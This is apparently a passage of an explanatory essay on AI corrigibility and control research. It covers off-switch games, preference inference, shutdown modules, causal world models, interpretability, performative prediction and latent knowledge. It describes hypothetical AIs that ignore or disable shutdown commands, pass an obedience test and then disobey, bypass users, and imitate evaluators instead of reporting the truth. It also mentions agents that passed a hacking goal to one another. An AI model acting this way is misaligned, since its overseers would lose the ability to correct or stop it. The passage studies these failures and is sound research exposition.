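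Both numbers are above 1. The faulty robot is unsure which is right and listens to the person, but nothing it could learn would make it choose the safe option or shut down. The mistake coincides with the −50 case 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The other 95% of cases add at most 1.9 on average, so the person would be better off not using the robot.

The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot has a correct prior and reward function and updates correctly. A wrong prior can do the same damage as a wrong sign. Carey argues that relying on these assumptions leaves a serious gap, because people most need a shutdown button when something else has gone wrong.

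He then tries several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can get an expected 0.9 by ordering the safe option and then shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But the faulty robot will take a route on which the button doesn't work if one is available. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot useless, because it shuts itself down.

Programmers could also give the robot, on shutdown, exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. Whether this works depends on trivial details. The robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its total reward, but avoids the button if doing so would slightly increase that reward, perhaps because it could use the button's parts for something else.

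### Preferences the machine has left out

A missing preference is a more likely mistake than a wrong sign. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell (2017) study a robot that receives orders and infers from them what the person wants. They prove that if the robot's model is right and the person sometimes errs, the optimal robot does better than one that follows every order. As it learns, it obeys less, and eventually it follows only the orders that really are best.

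Suppose a taxi can choose among three routes, which cost $10, $20 and $30 and take 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The passenger orders the middle one because the others cross icy bridges. The taxi's model wrongly includes only time and price, and no weighting of the two makes the middle route better than both others. The taxi can therefore explain the order only as a mistake, so it will never follow it, however often the passenger repeats it.

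Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that people cared about. Robots that lacked some of the features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first but still learned to outperform the always-obedient robot. Designers should therefore include too many features that people might care about rather than too few, though they can't include features they haven't thought of. This result supports Russell's preference for a broad prior.

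The team also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own judgment. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. A robot with a good model would have obeyed nearly all of them, so a lower share suggests that the model is missing features and the robot should go on obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others.

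Carey replied with a case that the test misses, in which a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one. The person always chooses the good action, and the robot records every choice as correctly predicted. After the trial period, the robot takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot passes its test and then ignores every shutdown order. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. It can be either, depending on the robot's model, which the robot can only partly check itself.

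### When the machine knows more than the person

Even a machine with a perfect model of people's preferences can have a reason not to defer, if it knows facts that they don't. The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the plan. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops this assumption.

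In the main example, an assistant has code that will delete files for a user. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

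If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The expected value is 1. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by waiting only when the code is new and running old code at once, because old code loses 1 at worst. The best policy therefore has the assistant bypass the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

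Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. The second case is more worrying for the control problem, because a machine more capable than people may see more than they do and also learn whatever they know.

Giving the user more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the full number, the assistant waits for only one of the two kinds of code. When it waits, the user can infer which kind of code it has, and knowing the full version number lets them use that information. If the assistant always waited, the user couldn't infer this.

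Giving the machine a limited way to send messages can have the same effect. In some games, adding a single possible message changes the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. But if the machine can tell the person *everything* it has observed, it can always defer without loss. This is a strong argument for research on making machines explain what they know, though it assumes people can understand the explanation.

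These results cover the best joint policy in a single decision, with a rational person and free communication. In the file example, bypassing the user is also good for the user. But an overseer who sees a machine act without permission can't easily tell whether it is using better information or a wrong model. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differences in belief between person and machine undermine their guarantees, and leave the problem to future work.

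### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences by itself

No amount of observation alone is sure to correct a machine's wrong model of what people want. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in 2018 in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. What people do depends both on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions, and a machine sees only the actions.

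Suppose somebody refuses every time the assistant offers to cancel their meetings. They might be rational and want the meetings. They might want the meetings cancelled but be anti-rational, meaning that they always choose what they want least. Or they might not care and refuse out of habit. All three explanations predict the same refusals, so the assistant can't tell which is right by watching for longer.

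When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help either, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as any. The true explanation may well be more complicated, since it has to describe a real person's biases.

The probability the assistant gives to the person being anti-rational affects a single decision the same way an error rate does. An assistant with 70% confidence in its plan would stop asking once that probability passed 46%. But unlike random errors, this doubt never averages out over many observations.

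No sensible designer would give the anti-rational explanation much weight. People work out one another's wishes every day by assuming that others mostly act to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that somebody has to supply such assumptions, because they can't be learned from data. Russell's third principle, that whatever the machine learns about preferences comes from behaviour, therefore leaves out assumptions the machine needs.

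In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that very small errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred preferences.

The earlier formula for an erratic person, who approves a plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), shows how this can happen. Suppose a manager approves hundreds of requests a day and hardly reads them, so β is 1,000. The manager approves a plan worth +20 to them 50.5% of the time. If the screen records 2% of approvals as refusals and the machine's model doesn't include this error, the recorded approval rate falls to 49.5%, and the machine concludes that the plan is worth −20.

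Some errors are harmless. If the machine in this example thought β was 500, it would estimate the plan's value at 10 instead of 20 but make the same decision. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the preferences that best fit a person's orders will choose the same actions even if it misjudges how erratic the person is. The robot that would be best under a correct model might choose different actions if it made that mistake. Designers may therefore do better with a cruder method whose mistakes they understand. They can also combine several kinds of evidence, such as what people say and what they choose, although each kind needs its own assumptions.

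The way companies collect preferences may add another error. They often show people two answers from a language model and require them to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues point out that some options are incomparable, for instance when one answer is kinder and the other more accurate. A perfectly rational person who is forced to choose may pick differently on different days. The machine then models the person as error-prone, and if it has no uncertainty, it stops deferring. Letting people answer "I can't say" and having the machine learn several utility functions instead of one restores the earlier results.

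### Making obedience a separate requirement

If learned preferences are this fragile, designers could require obedience directly instead of hoping it follows from uncertainty. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it.

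Adding a bonus for obedience to the machine's utility doesn't quite achieve this. A bonus of 100 outweighs one task worth 10, but not 20 such tasks together. An infinite bonus gives every obedient plan infinite value, so the machine can't rank useful plans above useless ones. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the machine compare plans first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and by usefulness only to break ties.

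*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses ranked rewards. It considers environments where an agent can shut down for a reward of 0 or rewire itself to receive a permanently higher reward than any it could earn honestly. It proves that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can satisfy five standard conditions for accepting correction in all such environments.

Strict ranking causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. If one plan has a 99.9999% chance of complying with a shutdown order and another has a 99.9998% chance, the machine must choose the first, however useless it is. It might then spend all its time protecting its off switch. Benavoli and colleagues see this problem with a rule like "do not kill", which could forbid driving a car, but they think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of it.

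Carey and Everitt take a different approach in their shutdown games, which are a family of causal influence diagrams. They begin with the ways a shutdown button can fail. The machine can ignore it. It can influence whether the person presses it. Or it can shut down but leave copies of itself running. Carey and Everitt then prove that the machine will not harm its overseer if three conditions hold:

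- the machine is *obedient*, so it shuts down when told to;
- the machine is *cautious*, so shutting it down does no harm;
- the overseer is *vigilant*, and gives the order whenever letting the machine continue would do harm.

If the overseer orders the machine to stop, an obedient machine stops, and stopping is safe because the machine was cautious. If the overseer doesn't give the order, a vigilant overseer has correctly judged that continuing is safe. A delivery drone that always obeys can still fail the test for caution, because switching it off above a crowd would make it fall on people.

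None of these conditions requires the machine to have the right prior over what people want, so a fully updated machine could still meet them. The difficulty is now that the human must be vigilant. The user in the file example couldn't be fully vigilant, because they didn't know which code they were approving. Likewise, an overseer who believes that a group of agents is isolated has no reason to stop them from coordinating. A more capable machine will usually know more than its overseer, so the guarantee is weakest for the most capable machines, where people need it most.

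### An experiment that could settle part of the dispute

In 2022 Yudkowsky also argued that nobody knew how to train a modern neural network to pursue a hidden human goal outside a simple, fully known environment. A network trained with AssistanceZero has since learned to help with unknown goals in Minecraft, but Minecraft is a fully known environment, so this doesn't refute his point about the real world. Researchers could still use the Minecraft assistant to test the argument about deference.

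Researchers could give the person an off switch and let the assistant disable the switch and keep watching. They would then vary how long the assistant had watched, how often the person pressed the switch by mistake, and whether the assistant had trained on the kind of goal the person had. For instance, the person might want to keep the trees on the site, when no goal in training had involved trees.

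Both sides should expect an assistant that has prepared for the person's goal to overrule mistaken presses more often as it learns, and to be right to do so. When the goal is unfamiliar, Yudkowsky expects the assistant to become confident anyway and treat the person's objections as errors, whereas Russell's proposal depends on the assistant staying unsure when its model is wrong. The test should measure how often the assistant obeys a *justified* press in that situation, and whether this falls as it learns more. Repeating the test with broader priors, including many features that turn out not to matter, would show whether the remedy Milli and colleagues suggest is enough.

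If obedience fell even with broad priors, designers would have strong evidence that they need a separate shutdown mechanism. If obedience held steady, Russell's case would be stronger, but only for machines that learn about people mainly by watching them work. A more capable machine could probably also read a year of someone's messages, which the assistant in Minecraft couldn't do.

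## Do trained networks have causal models, and can people read them?

A machine's behavior in untested conditions depends on its predictions as well as its goals. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a pizza delivery drone. Its goal is harmless, but if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, it will put the pizza down in traffic.

If ordinary training gives networks causal models of the world, engineers don't have to build those models in, as Sutton would expect. But a verifier can check plans only against a model that people have extracted from the network and examined.

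### How Pearl's view of language models changed

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie put all machine learning on the lowest of the three causal levels, association. They argued that a program that fits functions to data cannot answer questions about interventions, let alone counterfactuals.

ChatGPT made Pearl reconsider his proof. He gave it a puzzle from the book, in which a captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire and a prisoner dies, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered correctly that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway. Pearl told Mackenzie in 2023 that his proof had overlooked that the data might be text, which contains causal knowledge. He still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and he expected that it would need prompting from scratch to solve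 a puzzle with the same structure about inoculations.

He develops this in his interview with The Peterman Post. A medical article about smoking is a doctor's interpretation of data on smokers, so it already includes causal assumptions. A model trained on such articles inherits their writers' biases, but it also gets information from the higher levels, so it can answer higher-level questions without breaking any rule about what data can show.

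Pearl once said that faking intelligence amounts to having it, because the number of possible causal questions grows so fast with the number of variables that no machine could store all the answers. He now says that language models get around this by taking the answers from people. He proposes giving a model raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, letting it run some experiments, and seeing whether it can work as an automated scientist. He thinks today's models would fail without articles people have already written on the subject.

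### What an adaptable agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent which keeps making good decisions after many kinds of change to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

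The basic theorem makes four main assumptions:

- the agent makes a single decision, which does not affect the other variables that its utility depends on (a diagnosis doesn't change the disease);
- no single decision is best in every possible environment;
- the agent knows what has changed, and decides optimally after any change that sets or shifts a variable, or any random mixture of such changes;
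- the observer knows the agent's utility function.

In almost all environments of this kind, the agent's decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility, including variables the agent never sees.

The proof works by finding the point where the agent changes its mind. Suppose an AI decides which patients stay in hospital overnight. A night in hospital costs 1. A complication costs 4 if it happens at home and nothing extra in hospital, so the AI should keep a patient whose risk is above 25%. An observer wants to find out what the AI knows about a certain drug. The observer describes a group in which a share q of the patients get the drug and the rest are certain to have a complication, and asks what to do with a patient picked at random. When q is 0, the AI keeps the patient. When q is 1, it sends the patient home. If it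 switches at q = 5/6, the risk at that point must be exactly 25%:

5/6 × P(complication | do(drug)) + 1/6 × 1 = 25%

The risk with the drug is therefore 10%. If the same procedure gives 20% for patients who don't get the drug, the observer has learned from the AI's decisions alone that the drug halves the risk. The full proof repeats this for each variable, working back from the utility along every causal path.

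Real agents are not optimal. Richens and Everitt show that if an agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best ones, the recovered causal model has slightly wrong probabilities and may omit some weak links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has all it needs to decide well after such changes, whatever its utility function.

Here, "learning a causal model" means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. The network need not store anything that looks like a graph. The theorem also does not show that current training methods produce such agents. If the training data do not determine the causal structure, no agent can learn to be this adaptable from them. Carey's doubt still applies, since real systems cope with only some changes.

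### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goals instead of the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the current state in full and receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal with up to n steps, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

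An observer can then use the agent's behaviour to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 80%, δ is 20% and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the truth. With 401 steps, it is within about 3 points.

The observer extracts these probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot arm grips a cup successfully 70% of the time. The observer tells it to try ten times and *either* succeed at most r times *or* succeed more than r times. The robot's actions show which of the two it is pursuing. When r is 6, more than six successes is the likelier outcome, with a probability of 65%, but when r is 7, at most seven successes is likelier, at 62%. A competent robot therefore switches to the "at most" goal when r reaches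 7, and the observer can conclude, without looking inside the robot, that its grip works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 tries, the range is only one percentage point wide.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

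The method does not work on an agent that looks only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that is, and the paper proves that its behaviour puts no limits on the probabilities. Training that makes agents short-sighted for safety, as MONA does, may therefore leave less for an observer to extract.

Rare events are a bigger problem for control. If an accident has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the estimate from a perfect agent with 101-step goals could be anywhere from 0 to about 1 in 180. The car passing the bus had to keep its risk below 1 in a million, and an agent can be very competent by this theorem's standard without containing any information about risks that small.

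Later papers extend and limit the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that act partly at random or see only part of their world. It gives an exception for agents to which every state looks the same. Their best behaviour may not depend on the probabilities, in which case nobody can recover them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is not competent across the whole range of goals, a wrong model of the world can explain its behaviour as well as the true one.

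The extracted model also contains less causal knowledge than the one in the 2024 theorem. If two variables always change in the same time step, and no action changes just one of them, an agent can achieve every goal without knowing which causes the other. If someone later interfered with one of them, the agent would need to know which causes the other. Adapting to changed conditions therefore takes more causal knowledge than achieving new goals.

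### Why a world model does not reveal a goal

Neither theorem helps people find out an agent's goal, because the observer in the 2024 theorem already knows the utility function and the 2025 theorem takes the goal as an input. An accurate world model is useful for almost any goal. Levine points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. Goals can also come from unexpected places, as in the Hugging Face attack, where Levine says hundreds of agents got the goal of hacking the site from another agent, not from a person.

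An observer who is wrong about the goal will also extract the wrong model. Suppose the hospital AI assigns a loss of 5, not 4, to a complication at home. It then keeps patients whose risk is above 20%, so it switches at q = 8/9. An observer who assumes a loss of 4 will calculate that the risk with the drug is about 16%, but the AI's figure is 10%.

Inverse reinforcement learning has the opposite requirement, because it needs a known world model to infer a goal from behaviour. People may not be sure of a trained network's goal or its world model. The CoinRun agent's designers thought its goal was to reach the coin, and its behaviour in training gave them no reason to think otherwise.

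### Can language models reason about causes?

The theorems apply to agents that are already competent across many conditions or goals, and whether language models qualify is an empirical question. Early tests used causal questions written in words. CLadder, from 2023, turns randomly chosen causal graphs and probabilities into yes-or-no questions at all three levels. Corr2Cause tests judgments about the direction of causation. *CausalT5k* (2026) argues that such benchmarks don't distinguish between different mistakes, such as overlooking a common cause and reversing cause and effect.

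On CLadder, the first models did slightly better than chance, while recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores reveal almost nothing about causal reasoning. Many CLadder questions give two probabilities and ask whether an action would make an outcome more likely, and comparing the two numbers is nearly always enough to answer them. This shortcut would fail in the hospital with severe and mild patients, where treated patients recovered less often although the treatment helped.

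Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the CLadder questions, and it got 87% right. They then removed the causal graph and background conditions, which makes the questions unsolvable by formal causal reasoning. The accuracy of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions.

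They think the models most likely learned these patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. This remains an inference, because outsiders can't inspect the training data of most leading models. The results show that a high CLadder score isn't evidence that the models can reason about causes, though they may still be able to.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Pearl's test. It gave 13 models from five companies a simulated population and a list of variables named with random strings, so the models could not recall the answer from their training data. Each model had to find the direct causes of an outcome and estimate their effects. It had a fixed budget for observing part of the population or running experiments on it, and experiments used more of the budget than observations.

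If A affects B and B affects the outcome, changing A changes the outcome too, even though only B is a direct cause. An experimenter can distinguish direct from indirect causes by holding B fixed while changing A, but the models rarely did this. In tasks where all effects were linear, they ran such controlled experiments only at the largest budget, and then in only 15% of attempts. Of the errors that Liu and colleagues could trace to a cause, 94% in the linear tasks and 85% in the nonlinear ones came from the design of the experiments rather than the reasoning afterwards. One mid-tier model found the correct structure in 14 of 15 cases when given data from well-controlled experiments, but in only nine when given the same amount of data from badly controlled ones.

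When the budget was 125 times larger, success in finding the causal structure rose from 17% to 78% in the linear tasks and from 10% to 73% in the nonlinear ones. This counts against Pearl's prediction, since the variable names gave no clues about the causal structure. But the models were presumably trained on text about statistics and experiments, so they still had some human causal knowledge to draw on. The tasks were also easier than causal problems in medicine, because there were no hidden common causes. In the linear tasks, most of the gain came from checking more variables rather than from better experiments.

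A smaller study is less favourable to the models. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) asked models to recover a whole causal graph with a limited number of interventions. The score penalised both missing and wrong arrows. A classical algorithm scored 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32%, and GPT-5.4 scored 23%, about the same as a random graph. Both language models are several releases old, and Deb and colleagues present the results mainly as a check on the benchmark.

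The errors that Liu and colleagues traced suggest that language models are worse at choosing experiments than at drawing conclusions from good ones. In his reply to Pearl, Bengio describes a system in which one part proposes experiments and a guardrail rejects the harmful ones. The part that proposes experiments may therefore need more help than the part that interprets the results.

### Forecasting what an agent will do in new conditions

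*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much people can conclude about what an AI will do in a new environment after watching it for a long time in a familiar one. The paper assumes that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions in the familiar environment, and that it maximises expected utility according to its own model of the world.

The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar environment, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B, so the AI prefers B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the old data, 40% of patients had that blood pressure without the drug. All of them did well on B, and half did well on A. The data doesn't show how the other 60% would do at that blood pressure, so the AI's model could predict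 anything about them.

| | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who already had that blood pressure | 20% of all patients | 40% of all patients |
| Everyone else | 0% to 60% | 0% to 60% |
| Total that the AI might expect | 20% to 80% | 40% to 100% |

The AI might therefore believe B is up to 80 percentage points better than A, or up to 40 points worse. The paper constructs two world models that fit the old data exactly but lead to opposite choices, and the AI's behavior so far doesn't show which one it has.

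If 90% of the old patients had already had that blood pressure, and had done equally well, the AI would expect between 45% and 55% of patients to do well on A and between 90% and 100% on B. An observer could then be certain that it would choose B. Forecasts are more precise when the new conditions were already common in the old environment, and watching the AI in several environments narrows the range further. But if the AI learns only that something about a variable has changed, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

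Uncertainty about the AI's goal makes the forecast worse. Suppose the AI has learned a proxy for health that agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when a patient does well by that measure. The AI could then rate B anywhere from 64 points worse than A to 82 points better. If nobody knows how the proxy relates to health, the old behaviour contains no information about the AI's choice.

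The paper derives similar limits for what the AI believes about harm. With the figures above, the AI's behaviour is consistent with believing that giving B instead of A harms nobody, and also with believing that it harms 40% of patients who would have done well on A. It is even harder to establish whether the AI considers its decisions fair to different groups, because any behaviour is compatible with believing that they are fair.

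These limits are consistent with the two theorems about world models. Richens and Everitt's observer can see what the agent does after every possible change, including the one that matters here. Safety testers see only a small sample of conditions, and some of the most important ones, such as a real chance to disable an off switch, are hard to stage convincingly.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers who can examine a network's internals as well as its behaviour can test a hypothesis about what a part does by intervening on that part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes tests of necessity from tests of sufficiency. A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the part. It is sufficient if copying its activity from one run of the network into another produces the behaviour.

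An interchange intervention copies activity from one run of a network into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and researchers think it first adds the first two and stores the result in a particular place. They run it on 1 + 2 + 4 and on 3 + 5 + 1. Then they repeat the first run, but replace the activity in that place with the activity recorded there during the second run. If they are right, the stored value changes from 3 to 8, and the network's answer changes from 7 to 12. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) recounts how researchers used this method to score how faithfully a causal account describes a network, and extended it to large language models.

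Another experiment applied the same logic to a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. As Richens and Everitt describe it, Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2022 that the network's internal activity represented the state of the board. When they edited that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data. This showed that the network used its representation of the board to make its predictions, which a correlation between its activity and the board would not have shown.

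But the researchers knew the rules of Othello and what a board looks like, so they knew what to search for. Nobody has a list of everything that matters to an agent with internet access. The researchers also recovered the current state of a game, whereas a guardrail requires the agent's predictions about what its actions will lead to.

A more basic difficulty is that, to test whether a network carries out some algorithm, researchers have to choose how to match patterns of activity to the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that if they allow arbitrarily complicated matches, the test becomes vacuous, because many different algorithms then fit the same network. Allowing only simple matches avoids this, but it assumes that the network stores its information simply. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that networks often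 entangle several features, which also limits what researchers can learn by changing one of them. It adds that some researchers have stopped trying to explain networks from the inside and work towards measurable proxies instead.

According to Levine, people who monitor AI agents still rely mostly on the text that the agents write while reasoning. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked from such transcripts. Newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down, which will make this kind of monitoring harder.

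## Can prediction be kept apart from the pursuit of goals?

If people can't reliably read an agent's predictions from inside its network, they could ask a separate system that only predicts. Bengio intends the Scientist AI to be such a system. Its safety depends on a machine being able to model agents, plans and disasters without pursuing goals of its own. His team's theorem also assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training doesn't make them much more common.

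### Forecasts that make themselves true

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this year. If a trusted forecaster publishes a figure below 30%, depositors leave their money in the bank and the chance remains 10%. If it publishes 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. The forecaster would therefore be accurate whether it published 10% or 99%.

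A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.09 for publishing a 10% chance of failure and about 0.01 for publishing 99%. Training that scored forecasters on what happened after publication would therefore favour a forecaster that causes the bank to fail, because that outcome is easier to predict.

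Bengio and colleagues forbid that kind of scoring. They treat a released forecast as an intervention, in Pearl's sense. The Predictor estimates how likely the bank is to fail if the surrounding software publishes 10%, and how likely if it publishes 99%, but training never rewards it for what the software then does. The software looks for a figure q that is still the Predictor's answer after allowing for its release:

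q = Q(the bank fails | do(released forecast = q))

Both 10% and 99% satisfy this equation, so the software's written rules have to specify which one to use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a forecast can also make itself wrong. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam reaches 50%, the real chance might be 10% after such a forecast and 80% after a lower one. No figure then satisfies the equation, so the software can either publish the figure with the smallest error, which is just under 50%, or publish nothing.

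This is a good answer for a single training run. Training does not reward the Predictor for the bank's collapse, so it does not push the Predictor's errors in that direction. But somebody still has to choose which self-fulfilling forecast to release. Using a rule that people can read and dispute is an improvement, but the rule is still an objective and, like any other, may leave something out.

Prediction is harder to keep apart from the pursuit of goals over many training runs. Perdomo and colleagues study developers who keep retraining a model on outcomes that its earlier predictions influenced. Under certain conditions, this process settles at a point where the predictions match the outcomes they cause. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 99% are both such points. Bengio's rules forbid developers from keeping the version whose forecasts came true most often.

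The theorem covers only one training run, so it doesn't limit how much a market would favour Predictors that steer people. If ten companies sold Predictors, the ones whose errors happened to make their forecasts come true would look the most accurate and win customers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning about people from steering them, and discuss a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. A Predictor that most banks and governments consulted could steer people a great deal.

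### What people would say and what is true

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a system to report the information it has about things its developers can't check. Suppose developers train a network to judge whether programs are correct, using an engineer's verdicts as the training labels. The engineer always overlooks one kind of bug, which 5% of the training programs contain. A network that reports the truth scores 95%, while a network that predicts the engineer's verdict scores 100%.

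*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that when an evaluator makes mistakes that a network can learn, every network that does as well as possible in training imitates the evaluator. Perfect feedback doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a network is trained to judge whether programs are correct, and the evaluator would miss a certain bug. If that bug never appears in training, a truthful network and one that imitates the evaluator both score 100%, and the developers can't tell from the answers which one they have. They find out only when the bug turns up in a program that matters and the imitator calls the program correct. According to the paper, its results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI.

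The theorem's conclusions apply only if training doesn't favour any network over others that perform equally well, and Bengio's training is meant to do so. It records the engineer's verdict and the program's correctness as separate statements, and it favours compact explanations. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out success, but it shows how much success depends on this preference for compactness.

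In his November 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked which part of the programme might be hardest. He answered that the meaning of the hidden statements might drift. He had arguments against this happening but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether a sentence has the same meaning in the system as in an ordinary language model.

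That test could miss a network in which "X is true" has come to mean "a careful expert would say X". Ordinary language models learned from what people write, so their answers might well match the network's. The network would also pass the consistency tests that Bengio's team proposes, because a careful expert's opinions are consistent too. Only questions that experts get wrong would reveal the difference.

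Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a full solution. He imagines a system that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". With enough data and computing power, he says, people could trust its "true" and "false" answers, though it might answer "unknown" even when it has the answer. Future harm is rarely certain, so the guardrail relies on statements about its probability, such as "given the data, the probability of an outbreak is below 1%". That statement is either true or false, and the system can be confident about it. The guardrail blocks the action unless the system is confident that the statement is true.

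The 2026 paper makes this more precise. With a margin of 2%, for instance, an answer is overconfident if it gives something a probability below 1% when the exact posterior is above 2%, or above 99% when the exact posterior is below 98%. If the Predictor converges to the posterior as assumed, the share of such answers shrinks towards zero as training continues. But this is a share of the answers to questions that people and software normally ask, and an agent trying to get past a guardrail would look for unusual ones.

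Drift could also be the single misunderstanding that links all the errors in the mental-health chatbot example. Bengio's team expects such a misunderstanding to conflict with related statements. But a Predictor that took "this harms the user" to mean "people would say this harms the user" would miss every harm that people overlook, and its errors needn't conflict with anything people say.

A more capable machine might also use concepts that humans don't have. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* excludes this case by assuming that humans and the machine use the same variables.

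### Goals that arise inside the network

Training searches for a network that scores well, and it may find one that runs a search of its own. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned that such an inner optimiser might pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution similarly selected people's ancestors for leaving descendants, yet many people prefer to have no children.

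The LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor is likely to be a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter objects that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, not by confining an agent and ordering it to be accurate.

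The commenter is right about how training works, but a network fitted to past data can still learn to search. For example, searching for good moves helps it predict a chess champion's next move. The network applies this search to the champion's goal, and would do the same with a beginner's, without itself having the goal of winning. But because search helps prediction, an accurate Predictor probably contains machinery for planning, and a fault in how the network uses that machinery could do more damage than a fault in a lookup table.

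Bengio and colleagues answer that their argument about coordinated errors holds whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or an ordinary mistake. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it would have to reconstruct any long plan each time. An inner optimiser would also either be visible in the system's explanations or cause errors that training penalises.

In the 2025 talk, Bengio illustrated the rarity with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves to win, random play wins with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He proposes to measure how agentic a system is by the number of bits needed to pick out its successful behaviour. In this example, that is about 660 bits. By this measure, a more agentic Predictor must be rarer.

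Like the chatbot example, the calculation treats every success as a separate coincidence. By this method, the probability of winning 100 games in a row would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but a Go program that can win one game doesn't need to be any longer to win 100. Bengio's figure for the rarity of dangerous Predictors is therefore about right if networks resemble long lists of separate answers, but coordinated errors could be far more common if networks are more like short programs.

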